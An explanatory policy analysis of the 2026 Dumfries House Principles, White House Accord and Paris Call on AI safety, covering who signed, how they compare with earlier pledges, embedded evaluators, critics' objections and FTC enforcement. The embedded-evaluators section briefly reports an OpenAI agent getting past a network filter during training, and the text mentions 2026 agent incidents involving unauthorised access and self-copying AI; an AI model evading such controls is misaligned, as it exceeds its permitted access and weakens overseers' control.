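Each principle comes with "practical implications", some more specific than the headings. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Human decisions should also be real, not ceremonial sign-offs. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the text calls for international agreement on limits for biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself.

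#### Did the companies sign?

News reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But Freedom Bunker says the BBC reported that the companies agreed to the principles and that none has formally signed. Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*, a Romanian summary of the BBC story, also says they agreed. The five-page document lists no signatories, according to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026). Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the draft and attending the launch.

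The companies therefore appear to have helped write the principles and expressed support for them without signing, which leaves some doubt about what each one accepted. The King said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the public cannot tell which company objected to which passage. A company that later ignored the right to a human appeal could say that it had supported the project as a whole but never promised that measure.

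### What is new

The 2023 commitments to the White House are a useful comparison because Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed both those and the accord.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Eight commitments, some naming particular tests | Four layers of control, with no reported standard for passing | Named actions, several only "where appropriate" | Broad values with practical implications |
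| Deadline | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, agreed in December | None | None reported |
| Outside checking | Independent experts help to red-team models | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Independent evaluators assess models where appropriate | No checking body |
| Reporting | A public report on each significant new model | Reports to a board committee | Public disclosure of known risks; non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | None required |
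| Consequences of a breach | None stated | None announced | None stated | None |

Much of the testing and disclosure in these texts was already happening. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Five developers already had government testing agreements by then, and California required large developers to report on each new frontier model. For these companies, the Paris Call's promise to disclose capabilities and risks probably adds little.

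The accord's audits go further. Anthropic had already promised outside checks on whether it followed its safety framework. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia could now have auditors at least a year earlier. The board committees will be a smaller change for companies such as OpenAI, whose board has had a safety and security committee since 2024.

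Even if every company hires an auditor on time, the accord will not be the only reason. The agent incidents of 2026 had already given developers good reasons to look for outside help, and Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's wording on unauthorised access to those incidents. The shared dates may have had more effect than the promise itself. If, without the accord, one company would have hired an auditor in December and the others the following summer, the deadline could explain why the others hired sooner.

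The Paris Call's promise on shutdown is newer than its promises on evaluation, because earlier pledges concentrated on what a company should do before releasing a model. The Seoul commitments did cover stopping development, and they were stronger in one respect. Seoul signatories promised to stop if they could not keep severe risks below their thresholds, whereas Paris signatories promise to be able to stop. Both promises are necessary, because a company needs a working mechanism to halt a dangerous training run and may be unwilling to use it just before a launch.

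The main change in incident warning is in who takes part. Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, so they cannot receive the warnings its members share under their 2025 agreement. The Paris Call could lead to a warning channel that includes them, but its signatories have so far agreed only to explore the idea.

The Dumfries text is mostly familiar. Its call for safe and transparent AI resembles the Asilomar principles of 2017. Its passage on liability is more unusual and says that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Most earlier pledges described how to prevent harm but not who should pay for it. But a court would need much more detail to divide the cost of a cyberattack between a model's developer and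 the business that deployed it.

### Embedded evaluators

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that developers allow embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

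An embedded evaluator could learn things that a visiting auditor would miss. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. An auditor who came in December would depend on the company's records, but an embedded evaluator could have watched how staff responded and how long they took. Embedded evaluators could also examine models that a company uses internally and never plans to release.

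The value of the promise depends on who chooses the evaluators, which systems they can see, and whether they can publish a finding that the company dislikes. The two companies would have to settle these details. If a company can end an evaluator's contract at any time, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Long access is also risky, because people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their view of what is safe.

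It is unclear whether an embedded evaluator has started work at either company. The accord offers only indirect evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, which suggests the wider system of outside checks was unfinished almost three months after the two companies made their promises. However, an auditor and an embedded evaluator could be different people with different jobs. Announcing the evaluators' names, start dates and terms of access would resolve most of the uncertainty.

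### The case for the pledges

As with the 2023 pledges, supporters can argue that promises take effect sooner than laws and show legislators which measures work. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing the accord, which says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The shared dates also keep any company from falling behind by being audited first. They work best when all the main competitors join, which favours the accord over the Paris Call.

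Demis Hassabis told guests at the launch of the Dumfries principles that developers needed "time and space to get the science right", according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. Khaleej Times reports that he values the principles because they address questions about human values that regulation does not. According to Thesis9, campaigners and regulators can also quote the principles when a company breaks them.

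The principles could also help governments agree. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, to approve a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Companies that supported international limits on self-copying AI in 2026 would find it awkward to oppose similar limits a year later.

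### The objections

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, a serious omission. Suppose an independent evaluator finds that two companies' models each complete 30 out of 100 simulated attacks on a power grid. The first company considers 20 too many and withholds its model, while the second has set its limit at 50 and releases its model. If both have disclosed the result and can shut their models down, both have kept their Paris pledges, even though the second company's release exposes the public to the danger.

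The accord has the same weakness, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures allow too much risk. Minimum standards are due by 31 January, but Reuters describes them as internal standards, so they may differ between companies.

BetaKit questions how effective the Paris Call can be without wider support, especially from the United States and China. Google and Meta made comparable promises in the accord, so the gap in American companies' support is smaller than it appears, but no Chinese developer signed either text. American developers may therefore still argue, as Anthropic did in February, that they cannot stop while others continue.

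Critics also object to letting companies supervise themselves. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves and called the accord morally binding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could no longer act as if they alone decided what happens. He also criticised governments, which have offered developers tax breaks and sites for data centres while those developers warned them of the dangers.

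This is a good argument against treating the pledges as enough, but a weaker one against making them. As in 2023, the pledges could do harm if they took the place of a law. It is too early to tell whether they will, because a new Congress takes office in January 2027.

### Can the FTC enforce a public promise?

The one general US law that might apply when a company breaks a pledge is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead people acting reasonably and was material, meaning that it could affect what they bought or did. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

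The FTC has used this law for more than two decades against companies that broke their privacy policies. Many of those promises were voluntary, but customers could rely on them once a company had published them. The same reasoning could apply to AI safety. If a developer told business customers in January 2027 that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but had not hired one, it would be making a false statement about a present fact. A hospital that wanted a safe system might well choose the product because of that statement. The FTC could demand the company's records and bring a case.

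The accord may make such evidence easier to find. A company that follows it will have reports from its internal team, its auditor and its board committee. If those reports describe faults that the company publicly denies, the FTC would not have to rely on a leak or a departing employee.

Most of the autumn pledges would be much harder to enforce than the example suggests, often because their wording is too vague to be false. A company that "aims to" hold a board meeting can miss the date without having misled anyone, and a court would struggle to decide whether a developer had shown prudence at the frontier. The FTC would also need to show that the promises mattered to customers, since companies made them to a president, several governments and a king. That would be easier if a company repeated the promise on its website or in its advertising.

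If a company sincerely promises an audit in 2026 and openly cancels it in 2028, the original promise may not have been deceptive. The FTC is in a stronger position in privacy cases, because a company that changes its policy may still hold data that people gave it under the old one. Monthly chatbot subscribers, by contrast, can usually stop paying, although a business that has built its products around the model may find this expensive.

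Even when the FTC wins, it usually starts by ordering the company to stop. In 2011 it accused Facebook of sharing information that users had been told they could keep private. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted a 20-year order. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to win refunds for customers. An order could still be useful in AI, since later breaches can cost more than $50,000 each, but it would come after the first failure and perhaps after the harm was done.

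Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so enforcement depends on the agency's priorities. In the dispute over an antitrust waiver, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has been openly suspicious of the large developers. But he serves in an administration that presented the accord as its own achievement, and a lawsuit would draw attention to the accord's failure. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, and many states let customers sue as well.

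Strict enforcement may also lead lawyers to advise companies to promise less or to fill their promises with exceptions, since a company that says nothing about audits cannot mislead anyone about them. Mandatory reporting avoids this problem because companies cannot choose to say nothing. Illinois' ban on false statements about safety frameworks, which applies from 2027, would cover the accord's audits only if a company wrote them into its framework.
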